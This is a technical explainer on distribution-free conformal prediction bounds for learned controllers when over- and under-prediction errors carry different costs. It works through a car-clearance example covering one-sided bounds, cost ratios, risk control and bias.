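# Distribution-free uncertainty guarantees for learned controllers when error costs are asymmetric

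## Learned controllers, their prediction errors and conformal prediction

A learned controller is a control system with at least one part fitted to data. That part may be the policy that selects actions, the model of how the machine moves, the perception software, or the safety filter that overrides dangerous commands. Such controllers drive cars and steer robots around pedestrians. They act on predictions, and the harm from an error often depends on whether the prediction was too high or too low. For example, a car may crash if its model overestimates the room ahead, whereas an underestimate makes it brake unnecessarily.

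Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding such errors. It ranks the errors that a trained model made on data kept out of training, and uses the ranking to set a bound that will hold for the next error with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method is called "distribution-free" because it requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. It also works with any model, including neural networks too complicated to analyse.

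That last property explains much of conformal prediction's appeal in control. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for designing safe controllers, monitoring systems while they run and verifying them beforehand. The older approach is to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every permitted input. That problem is NP-hard, and exact methods scale poorly to the networks in real vehicles. Conformal prediction provides a probabilistic guarantee instead of certainty over all inputs.

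### Where predictions enter a controller

A car in city traffic might use a learned model to predict its clearance two seconds ahead for each action it could take. Clearance is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. A dangerous-side error occurs when the predicted clearance is greater than the actual clearance.

That number can be wrong for several reasons. The model of the car's own motion can be inaccurate. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name varying friction, actuator errors and noise in the state estimate as disturbances that physical models capture badly. On a wet road, the same braking command leaves the car closer to the obstacle than the model predicts. Perception can also be wrong, for example when a detector places the back of a van a metre farther away than it is.

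Controllers also face uncertainty from other road users, who choose their own movements. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) describes a system with three learned parts for a robot among moving agents. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) proposed actions, a recurrent neural network predicted where the other agents would go, and a neural safety filter corrected the policy to keep the robot outside conformal bounds around the predicted paths. In simulation, the filter cut the policy's collisions by 80%. The guarantee assumes that the other agents move the same way whatever the robot does. This is only roughly true in traffic, since drivers react to a car that brakes.

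Learned safety values are a less visible source of error. Some controllers evaluate a function that is non-negative in states from which some sequence of actions still avoids a crash, and negative in all others. According to Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, engineers can compute this function on a grid for systems with up to about six state variables, but usually train a neural network to approximate it for larger systems. The network makes a dangerous-side error if it returns a positive value in a state where a crash is unavoidable. Such errors are hard to identify afterwards, because a single drive does not show what would have happened under different actions.

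### How a prediction error becomes an unsafe action

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way of acting on predictions. The controller selects the sequence of actions over a short horizon that best meets its objective while satisfying its constraints. It carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and plans again. The car might plan two seconds ahead, ten times a second, under the constraint that predicted clearance never falls below 2 metres. Replanning corrects many errors before they matter. But tyre grip limits how quickly the car can slow down or turn, so if the model over-predicts clearance until late in the approach, there may be no plan left that satisfies the constraint.

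A control barrier function turns the safety requirement into a test on a single step. It is a function h of the state, non-negative in safe states, such that from every safe state at least one available action satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

Here the designer chooses γ, which must be above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.2, h may lose at most a fifth of its value in one step. Smaller values of γ therefore keep the system farther from the edge of the safe set, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains. If the controller meets the condition at every step, h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value. This lower bound is never negative if the system starts safe, so the system stays safe. A safety filter can enforce the condition by replacing a proposed action with the nearest action that passes.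 The planner can also include the condition as a constraint, as in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020).

All of this assumes that the controller knows the next state, but a learned controller can only predict it. Let h be the car's clearance minus a required 2 metres, let γ be 0.8, and let one step last the full two seconds for simplicity. The car has 10 metres of clearance, so h is 8. The condition requires h to be at least 1.6 after the step, which means a clearance of at least 3.6 metres. The model predicts a clearance of 4 metres for the action "hold speed", so the action passes. But the actual clearance is 1.5 metres, so h is −0.5 and the car has left the safe set even though every check succeeded. If the model had instead predicted 3 metres when the actual clearance would have been 5.5, the filter would have rejected a safe action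 and the car would have braked needlessly.

The condition has some slack. An action that only just passes has a predicted h of (1 − γ) times the current value, and the car stays safe if the over-prediction is no larger than that. In the example this is 1.6 metres. The slack shrinks with h, so it is smallest when the car is closest to the obstacle. At a clearance of 3 metres, h is 1 and the slack is only 20 centimetres. Even with a cautious γ, designers therefore need to know how large the prediction error can be. They tighten the constraint by a safety margin that allows for this error, and conformal prediction is one way to set the margin.

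Clearance alone makes a poor barrier function for a real car, because braking has limits. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow by 8 metres per second each second needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a stationary obstacle, h is still positive but a crash is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues computed the safe states of a small model car on a track and likewise found that the safe region shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises. A practical barrier function therefore has to include speed, but clearance alone is enough to show how a prediction error affects the test.

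### Split conformal prediction

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to papers that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators published in 1998 and 1999. In its full form, conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate value of the quantity to be predicted, which is rarely practical with a neural network. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a version for regression that fits the model once and calibrates it on separate data. They called it an inductive confidence machine. Most authors now call it split conformal prediction, and Lindemann and colleagues use it throughout their survey.

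1. Fit the clearance model on training drives, then freeze it.
2. Hold out n other examples, each consisting of a predicted clearance and the clearance that the car actually had two seconds later. These are the calibration data.
3. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the prediction missed. The usual choice is the absolute error.
4. Choose α, the permitted probability of a miss. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the score of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
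5. For each new prediction, report the interval from q below the predicted clearance to q above it.

With 199 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the rank k is 190. If the 190th smallest absolute error is 1.8 metres and the model predicts 4 metres, the interval runs from 2.2 to 5.8 metres.

The coverage of this interval, meaning the probability that it contains the actual value, is at least 1 − α. The proof uses only the ranks of the n calibration scores and the new example's score, which is not yet known. If no two scores are equal and the new example arose in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest). The probability that it ranks k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − α.

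If the new score ranks k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so it is at most q, the kth smallest calibration score. If it ranks above k, at least k calibration scores are below it, so it exceeds q. The actual clearance therefore lies in the interval exactly when the new score ranks k or lower, which completes the proof. Ties can only raise the coverage.

For the car, the coverage is 190/200, or exactly 95%. In general, if no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the example that has yet to arrive, and it matters most in small samples. With 100 calibration examples, the 95th smallest score would give coverage of 95/101, about 94.1%, whereas the formula gives rank 96 and coverage just above 95%. With fewer than 19 examples, the formula gives a rank higher than n, and the only valid 95% bound is infinite.

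### What the guarantee assumes

The proof does not depend on how the model works or on the shape of the error distribution, so the interval is valid even if the errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, or the model is bad. A bad model does make the interval wide. If clearance predictions miss by more than 10 metres one time in ten, a 95% interval of this kind is still valid but too wide to be useful for driving in a city.

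The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, as do draws without replacement from a finite pool, although the latter are not independent. An engineer could approximate exchangeability by taking one random moment from each of 199 drives and applying the bound at a random moment of the 200th, provided that the roads, the weather and the controller stay the same. Successive frames of a single drive are not exchangeable, and data from a first winter are not exchangeable with calibration data from the summer before. Using the bound can also break exchangeability, since a car that brakes earlier because of it will meet different situations from those in the calibration data.

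Exchangeability can also fail because of how the analyst uses the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise in which someone has two finished models, keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data, and then calibrates it on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on those examples. The new example had no part in the choice, so its score tends to be larger than theirs. Choosing between models requires separate held-out data.

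### What the 95% is an average over

The probability in the proof covers the draw of both the calibration data and the new example. If many teams each recorded their own 199 drives, computed their own q and tested it on one further drive, about 95% of them would find the actual clearance inside the interval. This property is called marginal coverage. Lindemann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in simulation, with a robot that had to reach two locations using noisy sensors. They computed a 95% bound on the sensor error 500 times, each time from fresh calibration data. The bound held in 96.3% of the trials with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, all within the range that chance would produce.

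A team with one car to release needs to know instead how often the q it has computed will hold over all future drives. This frequency is the calibration-conditional coverage, also called training-conditional coverage. A team that happened to record easy drives gets a q that is too small, and keeps it for every later drive. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the coverage of a particular q varies around 95%, and varies less with more data. With 199 examples its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so a team could easily have a bound with only 93% coverage and no sign of it.

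*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vovk with a proof, published in 2012, that split conformal prediction is unlikely to fall far short of its target coverage. This result requires more than exchangeability, because exchangeable examples can share a common influence, such as one unusually quiet month, and then even a very large calibration set may not resemble later data.

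The 95% is also an average over situations. Suppose the car spends 90% of its time on open road, where the interval holds 98% of the time, and 10% at junctions, where it holds 68% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but at junctions the interval fails almost one time in three. Engineers can calibrate separately for a few broad categories if they have enough data for each. When situations vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage in every one with intervals of useful width unless it makes further assumptions.

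### Which side the misses fall on

The absolute error gives the same score to a prediction 3 metres too high and one 3 metres too low. The guarantee therefore limits how often the true value falls outside the interval, but not on which side.

Suppose two cars have models that made the same 199 absolute errors, so q is 1.8 metres for both. In car A's data, the nine errors larger than 1.8 metres were all over-predictions, meaning the obstacle was much closer than the model predicted. In car B's data, all nine were under-predictions. Both cars have the same interval and the same 95% coverage, but the obstacle will be closer than the interval's lower end about one time in twenty for car A and hardly ever for car B. Two-sided coverage of 95% implies that dangerous misses happen at most 5% of the time, because they are a subset of all misses, but it does not imply a rate of 2.5% on each side.

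The traffic determines which of the two cars a real model resembles. A vehicle that cuts in can suddenly remove 10 metres of clearance, which makes the prediction too high. A vehicle ahead that turns off can add 10 metres, which makes it too low. The mix of such events on the calibration roads determines where the large errors fall, and nobody can work out that mix from the coverage figure. *With Malice Towards None* (2019), a paper on equal coverage across groups of people, warns that skewed scores can spread the misses unevenly over the two tails, and offers a variant that controls each tail separately.

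Zhou and colleagues replace the symmetric interval with one that follows estimated lower and upper quantiles, so it can be wider on one side and can change with the situation. This helps avoid needless caution, which is their aim, but an asymmetric interval does not solve the problem by itself. Their score is the larger of the overshoots at the lower and upper ends, so a single q still controls one combined miss rate. Because only the lower end enters their safety constraint, part of the permitted miss rate may go to errors that could never have caused a crash.

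To control the direction of errors, one has to rank the errors in each direction separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this with signed errors, allowing a miss rate of α/2 on each side, and note that the result is strictly stronger than ordinary two-sided coverage. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) permits a different rate for each tail, including for data that change over time. For the car, the upper end of the interval does not affect safety, so all of α can go to a one-sided bound on over-prediction.

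## Deciding which error is dangerous and what to guarantee

Allocating all of α to over-prediction makes sense only if over-prediction is the one error that can cause a crash. That depends on how the controller uses the prediction, so the designer has to determine which error is dangerous before calibrating.

### From a hazard to a signed error

Start with the hazard "the car hits the vehicle ahead". The action that leads to it is holding speed when the car should have braked. The controller holds speed when the predicted clearance is large enough, so the harmful mistake is a prediction that is too large. Define the signed error as

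e = predicted clearance − actual clearance

A positive e is then the dangerous-side error, and a negative e makes the car brake for nothing.

Braking unnecessarily is usually a nuisance, but in dense traffic it can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the detector mistakes a cloud of steam for an obstacle and reports 3 metres of clearance when there are 40. The error is −37 metres, the car makes an emergency stop, and the driver behind has no time to react. For this hazard, negative errors are the dangerous ones. The model and the predicted quantity are the same as before, and only the decision has changed.

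The costs assigned to each error can greatly change when a controller should stop. In a toy driving problem from Wang and Dobriban (2026), *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keeping speed when the space ahead is occupied costs 60, stopping on a clear road costs 6, and stopping for a real obstacle costs 2. If p is the probability of an obstacle, the expected cost is 60p for keeping speed and 6(1 − p) + 2p for stopping. Stopping has the lower expected cost once p exceeds about 9%. These costs leave out any vehicle behind. If a close follower raised the cost of a needless stop from 6 to 30, the threshold would rise to about 34%. A controller that kept the 9% threshold would make many emergency stops for obstacles that do not exist.

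One remedy is to give each hazard its own bound. The car could ease off whenever the clearance might be too small, but make an emergency stop only when even an optimistic estimate of the clearance is too small. It would then make an unnecessary emergency stop only if it greatly underestimated the clearance.

### Four possible guarantees

Suppose the controller subtracts a safety margin from the predicted clearance and acts on the result, the reported clearance. The overshoot is the amount by which the reported clearance exceeds the actual clearance, or zero if it doesn't. A designer could aim for any of four guarantees.

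| Target | Example for the car | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided miss rate | An overshoot occurs at most 1% of the time | The size of an overshoot, and all excess caution |
| Separate budgets for the two sides | The same, and the actual clearance exceeds a stated upper value at most 10% of the time | The size of a miss on either side |
| Expected loss | The overshoot averages at most 2 millimetres | The size of a rare overshoot, within what the average permits |
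| Joint limits on frequency and severity | An overshoot occurs at most 1% of the time, and the worst 0.1% of outcomes average at most 50 centimetres | The single worst overshoot, and excess caution unless the loss includes it |

The three guarantees permit very different errors. A 1% miss rate allows any of these in 1,000 predictions: ten overshoots of 20 centimetres, ten of 8 metres, or one of 2 metres. The 2-millimetre limit on the average excludes the ten 8-metre overshoots, which average 8 centimetres over the 1,000 predictions, but still permits the single 2-metre overshoot. The limit on the worst 0.1% excludes both the 8-metre and the 2-metre overshoots.

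Separate error budgets are worth having when both directions can cause harm, as with the emergency stop, but they make the interval wider. In simulations on skewed data from *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, an ordinary 90% interval had 90.5% coverage on the lower side and 100% on the upper side, so practically every miss was on the lower side. Calibrating each side at 95% raised lower-side coverage to 95.2% and made the interval about 15% wider on average. The combined interval can also cover more than the 90% the designer asked for by allowing 5% error on each side. Its overall coverage can settle anywhere between 90% and 95%, and more data does not remove the excess.

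Expected loss is a more general target than miss rate, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) explains is the expected value of a loss that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The standard method requires a loss that never increases as the margin grows. Overshoot meets this condition, but a loss that also penalizes excess caution does not, because it falls at first and then rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) revisits a counterexample in which the standard guarantee fails for such a loss, and shows that approximate control is still possible if the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate margins. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers guarantees that depend on the algorithm's stability, which is roughly how little its output changes when the data change slightly. It is simpler to guarantee a limit on overshoot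 alone and then choose the smallest margin that meets it.

Limits on severity use two measures from finance. Value at risk is a quantile of the loss, such as the level the loss exceeds 1% of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average loss beyond such a quantile. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives distribution-free upper bounds on both from held-out losses. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) works with weighted averages of the loss quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), an earlier method of this type tends to overestimate the risk.

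Some of that caution is unavoidable, because calibration data contain little information about rare disasters. If 1,000 independent examples include no 60-metre overshoot, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. An event of that size and probability would by itself add 18 metres to the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. Without an upper limit on the loss, no amount of data could bound that average. For the car, an overshoot cannot exceed the largest clearance the model can report, because actual clearance is never negative.

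Like marginal coverage, all four targets are averages over situations unless the designer requires a stronger guarantee. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a method that also controls the average risk over user-defined groups, which for the car could include junctions.

### The cost-optimal quantile

A designer who can assign a cost to each direction of error can derive the best clearance to report. Let c_over be the cost per metre of overstating the clearance and c_under the cost per metre of understating it. Let r be the reported clearance and F(r) the probability that the actual clearance is at most r in the current situation.

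Now raise r by a tiny amount δ. With probability F(r), the report was already too high, and the cost rises by c_over · δ. With probability 1 − F(r), the report was too low, and the cost falls by c_under · δ. The expected cost therefore changes by

δ · [c_over · F(r) − c_under · (1 − F(r))]

For small r the bracket is negative, so raising the report saves money. For large r it is positive. The expected cost is lowest where the bracket is zero, which gives

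F(r) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

If over-predicting the clearance costs 99 times as much per metre as under-predicting it, the right-hand side is 1/100, so the best report is the 1% quantile, the clearance that the actual value falls below one time in a hundred. With equal costs, the best report is the median. Statisticians call this two-slope cost the pinball loss.

This result is an optimal choice for someone who knows F. It is not yet a guarantee, because nobody knows F for a real road. A network trained on the pinball loss produces an estimate of the quantile, and the estimate can be wrong even when its average cost looks good. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) proves a bound that shows how wrong. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and let D be the steepest slope of F. The actual miss rate in a given situation then differs from the intended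 one by at most

√(2 · D · excess expected cost)

where the excess is measured against the true quantile. Take D = 0.2 per metre and an excess of 0.01, which is the cost of about one centimetre of over-prediction. The square root is about 0.06, so a report intended as the 1% quantile could be too high 7% of the time.

If the data are exchangeable, conformal calibration can correct the estimated quantile so that the average miss rate is at most 1%, but it does not make the reported value cost-optimal in each situation. The cost ratio determines the target level, and calibration then uses data to find how far the model's estimate must move to reach it.

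The derivation also assumes that cost grows in proportion to the error. This is crude for driving, since overestimating the distance to an obstacle by a metre hardly matters when it is 40 metres away but can be decisive at 3 metres. If all that matters is whether the car ends up too close, the problem reduces to comparing probabilities, as in the choice between keeping speed and stopping.

### Is the cost ratio arbitrary?

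Rearranging the formula shows that, under linear costs, any choice of α implies a cost ratio of (1 − α)/α. A designer who chooses α = 5% therefore acts as if a metre of over-prediction were 19 times as bad as a metre of under-prediction. Choosing 1% implies a ratio of 99, and 0.1% implies 999. Many engineers would object that a figure such as 99 is invented, or that it puts a price on injury, but the usual reply is that choosing α does the same thing implicitly.

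Setting α involves weighing harm against usefulness, even if the engineer regards it only as a safety limit. With α at zero, a distribution-free margin would be infinite and the car would never move, so whoever set α above zero accepted some risk to make the car useful. Using a plain miss rate is also a choice about how to weight errors, because it counts an overshoot of 10 centimetres the same as one of 10 metres.

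The reply seems right, but it shows only that some trade-off is unavoidable, not that any particular ratio is correct. The ratio compares metres of prediction error, and most overshoots hurt nobody, so deriving a value for injury from it requires an estimate of how often an overshoot leads to a crash. A single ratio also hides the fact that the errors can harm different people, since passengers lose time to needless braking but a pedestrian may be the one hit in a crash.

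The ratio could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table below shows the consequences when the true ratio is 99 and the prediction errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation. Costs are relative to the cost of using the correct ratio.

| Ratio used | Implied α | Margin, normal errors | Cost, normal errors | Margin, heavy-tailed errors | Cost, heavy-tailed errors |
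|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.2% | 1.33 m | 2.1 | 0.99 m | 1.9 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 m | 1 | 2.62 m | 1 |
| 990 | 0.1% | 3.09 m | 1.2 | 5.88 m | 1.5 |

The permitted miss rate changes almost tenfold in each direction, while the margin changes much less if the errors are normally distributed. In both cases, understating the danger is the worse mistake, which is a reason to round the ratio up when unsure. That reason is weaker for heavy-tailed errors, where the margin more than doubles. A car that needs an extra 6 metres of clearance may be unable to merge in city traffic, and a linear cost does not capture that.

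A higher cost ratio also requires more calibration data. The smallest calibration set that gives a finite bound has as many examples as the cost ratio, rounded up, which is 10, 99 and 990 for the three rows of the table.

### Prediction sets for risk-averse decisions

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* whether a bound on the outcome is the right thing to give a decision maker. For someone who wants the highest average utility, the answer was already known. If the forecast probabilities are calibrated, meaning correct on average among all cases that receive the same forecast, no policy based on the forecast alone does better than acting as if the forecast were true.

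A risk-averse decision maker wants something else: a level of utility that the outcome will reach with high probability. Kiyani and colleagues formalise this as choosing an action a(X) for each situation X, together with a certificate ν(X), so that

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the outcome and u the utility. The aim is to make the certificate as high as possible on average. They prove two results about this problem. If all the decision maker knows is a prediction set with marginal coverage of 1 − α, and α is below one half, the best policy against the worst distribution consistent with that coverage is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. This is the max-min rule.

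The other, more surprising result is that a well-designed prediction set discards no information that matters for the decision. Suppose someone who knows the full distribution has found the best action and certificate for each situation. The outcomes for which that action achieves at least the certified utility form a prediction set. This set has coverage of 1 − α because the certificate holds with probability 1 − α, and applying the max-min rule to it yields a certificate at least as good.

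Under this construction, the hazard determines the shape of the best set for the car, just as it determined which sign of error is dangerous. Holding speed becomes worse as clearance shrinks, so its set contains every clearance above some value, which is a one-sided lower bound. An emergency stop in front of a close follower is worst when the road is clear, so its set contains every clearance below some value. In practice the distribution is unknown, so Kiyani and colleagues provide an algorithm that estimates the sets with any predictive model and then calibrates them. As in split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the certificates are low.

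The weak point is the remaining α. A decision maker who cares only about a quantile has no reason to distinguish a mild outcome outside the set from a fatal one. Wang and Dobriban therefore minimise the expected loss instead. They show that if a set has coverage of at least 1 − α in the situation at hand, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside the set + α · (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

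with the second term dropped if it is negative. Apply this to their driving costs when the prediction set contains only states with a clear road ahead, and leave turning aside. Keeping speed costs 0 inside the set and 60 outside, so its worst expected loss is 60α. Stopping costs 6. The max-min rule keeps speed whatever α is, but the expected-loss rule stops once α exceeds 10%. If a collision cost 600, it would stop above 1%.

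Their experiments support this. On chest X-rays with the original costs, the two approaches performed similarly. With the cost of severe errors multiplied by ten, the losses of the quantile-based method rose sharply at larger α, while their method stayed stable and made almost no critical mistakes. On the driving images, the quantile-based method started to do worse at an α of about 3%. The formula assumes coverage in every situation, but their algorithm guarantees it only on average. Misses could be concentrated where they do the most harm, so the lower losses were observed in experiments but are not guaranteed.

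Averaging over actions causes a similar problem. If the car overtakes in 2% of its decisions, a 5% overall miss rate would permit a miss every time it overtakes. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this by making the guarantee conditional on the selected action. This is harder than calibrating for fixed groups such as junctions, because the prediction sets influence which action the system selects.

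Standard conformal prediction treats every miss as equally important. *Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), instead weights nonconformity scores by risk and guarantees an upper limit on the risk from outcomes that the prediction set omits. In a driving version, leaving "pedestrian" out of the set would count for more than leaving out "plastic bag". As with any weighted loss, the guarantee is only as meaningful as the weights. The method also tries to reduce "ambiguity risk", because a set with too many possibilities is of little use to whoever must act. It met strict risk limits in adversarial tests and did better than all the alternatives on a large clinical benchmark.

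### Guaranteeing the decision directly

A prediction set can miss the outcome without spoiling the decision. Suppose the car's interval runs from 2.2 to 5.8 metres and the actual clearance is 7. The interval missed the clearance, but holding speed was even safer than predicted. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Robustness Control* that coverage is sufficient but not necessary for a good decision. They define robustness as the probability that the loss stays within its certified limit, and choose the prediction set to meet a target for robustness instead of coverage.

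Their example is an investor who divides money between two assets. A set with 90% coverage led to decisions that were robust 98% of the time, with a certified loss limit of 1.93. When they required only 90% robustness, a set with 56% coverage was enough, and the certified limit fell to 1.25. The gap was wider on US stock data from 2012 to 2020. With box-shaped sets and a 90% target, the coverage-based method was robust 99.9% of the time and certified a limit of 3.79, compared with 90.9% and 1.16 for the direct method. The two methods had nearly the same average loss.

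The extra robustness is waste for an investor, but in a vehicle people may have relied on it even though nobody specified it. A designer who switched methods at the same α could see the failure rate rise from 0.1% to 9%, so it would be sensible to lower α at the same time. The direct guarantee also applies to only one loss function and one way of choosing actions. If engineers later change the planner, they have to calibrate again, whereas a set with valid coverage supports any decision that guards against everything in it. Both approaches need exchangeable data. Hu and colleagues obtain their exact finite-sample guarantee through a separate calibration step, and without that step robustness can fall short by an amount that shrinks as the data grow.

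For a single number such as clearance, a one-sided bound captures most of the benefit. If the harm from an action grows steadily as clearance shrinks, the loss stays within its certified limit exactly when the actual clearance is at or above the lower bound, so one-sided coverage and robustness are the same event. They differ when the outcome has several dimensions, such as the positions of everyone at a crossing. A pedestrian who walks away from the road faster than predicted counts as a coverage miss but does not make the car's plan less safe.

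## Computing a bound on the dangerous side from calibration data

Split conformal prediction gives a one-sided bound when the scores keep the sign of each error. For each of 199 held-out examples, the score e is the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance. With α = 0.05 the rank is ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190, as before, so the safety margin q is the 190th smallest score, counting from the most negative. While driving, the car subtracts q from each predicted clearance and acts on the result.

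If q is 1.5 metres and the model predicts a clearance of 4 metres, the car acts on 2.5 metres. By the same ranking argument as for absolute errors, the next score exceeds q with probability 10/200, so 5% of the time the actual clearance is less than the one the car acts on.

Under-predictions sit at the bottom of the list, where their size doesn't affect the margin. If a van turns off and leaves the prediction 30 metres too low, the signed error has the same effect as that of a prediction 1 centimetre too low. The absolute error would be one of the largest scores and would raise the margin. The margin can be negative if the model under-predicts almost all the time. A cautious designer can then set it to zero, which keeps the guarantee.

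### What it costs to guard the harmless side

Suppose the designer instead wants an interval with a 2.5% miss rate on each side. Each side then needs its own sorted list of scores and uses the score of rank ⌈200 × 0.975⌉ = 195, rather than the 190th score used for the one-sided bound. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the 190th score is typically about 1.645 standard deviations and the 195th about 1.96. The one-sided bound's margin is therefore about a sixth smaller than the interval's margin on the dangerous side. For heavy-tailed Student t errors with three degrees of freedom, it is about a quarter smaller.

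The score at the higher rank is also less dependable. Only four of the 199 scores lie above the 195th, so a few unusual drives can change its value considerably.

### Margins that change with the situation

A single q gives the car the same margin on an empty road as behind a wobbling cyclist. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a model that estimates quantiles of the outcome for each situation, such as a network trained on the pinball loss. These estimates adapt to the situation but carry no guarantee. On eleven standard datasets, neural networks with a 90% coverage target averaged 88.5%, and the paper cites other work in which coverage ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

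Their remedy is to calibrate the estimated quantiles. In the basic version, both ends of the interval share one correction:

score = max(lower estimate − actual value, actual value − upper estimate)

The score is positive if the actual value falls outside the estimated interval and negative if it falls inside. The method takes the score at the usual rank and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the score is negative. The other version keeps a separate list of scores for each end, so each end has its own correction and its own permitted miss rate.

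With neural networks, the shared correction gave intervals with an average length of 1.40, compared with 2.16 for ordinary split conformal prediction and 1.81 for an older method that divides each error by an estimate of its typical size. The older method has to learn the typical size from errors on the training data, which are very small when a network has nearly memorised those data. Separate corrections increased the average length by 13% for neural networks (from 1.40 to 1.58) and by 11% for random forests (from 1.41 to 1.57).

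The car needs only a lower bound on clearance, so the whole 5% error allowance can go to that side. The network estimates the 5% quantile of clearance, the score is this estimate minus the actual clearance, and the 190th smallest score is the correction. If the network estimates 3.1 metres on the empty road and 1.6 metres behind the cyclist, and the correction is 0.3 metres, the car acts on 2.8 and 1.3 metres.

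### Models that are wrong in one direction

Suppose a badly aligned camera makes every predicted clearance half a metre too high, and the remaining errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the calibration data come from the same camera, every signed score rises by half a metre, and the one-sided margin grows from 1.645 to 2.145 metres. The reported clearance is then the same as it would be with a well-aligned camera.

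A symmetric interval does worse here. Its centre moves up by half a metre, but its half-width grows only from 1.96 to 2.18 metres, so its lower end rises by 28 centimetres. Overall coverage is still 95%, but dangerous misses rise from 2.5% to 4.6% of predictions and now make up nearly all the misses.

Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias*, prove that a constant bias b lengthens a symmetric interval by at most 2|b| and doesn't change the length of an interval with a separate correction for each side. Separate corrections normally produce longer intervals, as Romano and colleagues found, but a large enough bias can make the symmetric interval the longer one.

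Separate corrections can give the shorter interval only if 2|b| is at least the extra length they would add with an unbiased model. Cheung and colleagues state that this condition guarantees a shorter interval, but it doesn't, because 2|b| is only an upper limit on how much the symmetric interval grows. With the misaligned camera, the limit is 1 metre, but the actual growth is 44 centimetres. If separate corrections added 70 centimetres with an unbiased model, the condition would hold and the symmetric interval would still be shorter.

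It did pick the right method in their medical test. They predicted eight quantities for planning radiotherapy from CT scans made with few X-ray images, and calibrated on only 19 patients at a time. Separate corrections gave shorter intervals for four quantities and longer ones for the other four. On average, the intervals were 565 cubic centimetres shorter for body volume, where the bias was 287 cubic centimetres, but 365 longer for heart volume, where the bias was only 20. With 19 patients and a permitted miss rate of 7.5% per side, each correction has to use the largest error on its side, so one unusual patient can determine the interval length for everyone.

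A one-sided bound largely avoids this trade-off, since its correction includes the bias and it has no second tail to cover. But the bias must be present in the calibration data. In a weather-forecasting test where Cheung and colleagues added a steadily growing bias, separate corrections kept the intervals at a constant length because the method recalibrated on the latest 1,000 points. If someone knocks the car's camera out of line after calibration, a fixed q does not correct for the new bias.

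### Bounding the average loss

A designer who cares about the size of an overshoot can choose the margin by conformal risk control instead. Let λ be the margin, and let R̂(λ) be the average loss that the n calibration examples would have had with that margin. Besides never rising as λ grows, the loss must have a known maximum B. *Conformal Risk Control* selects the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

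where α is now a tolerated average loss instead of a miss rate. The second term allows for the possibility that the next example has the worst possible loss.

The proof compares the selected margin with the smallest margin at which all n + 1 examples, including the next one, have an average loss of at most α. This second margin can't be computed because it depends on the next example. The next loss is at most B, so any margin that passes the rule also meets this requirement, and the selected margin is therefore at least as large as the second margin. By exchangeability, the next example's expected loss at the second margin is at most α, and a larger margin cannot increase it. Angelopoulos splits this argument into two parts, showing that a monotonic loss makes the rule stable and that stability is enough to control the risk.

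If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the rule reduces to the one-sided bound. With 199 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the rule requires (misses + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05. This allows at most nine calibration misses, so the margin is again the 190th smallest score.

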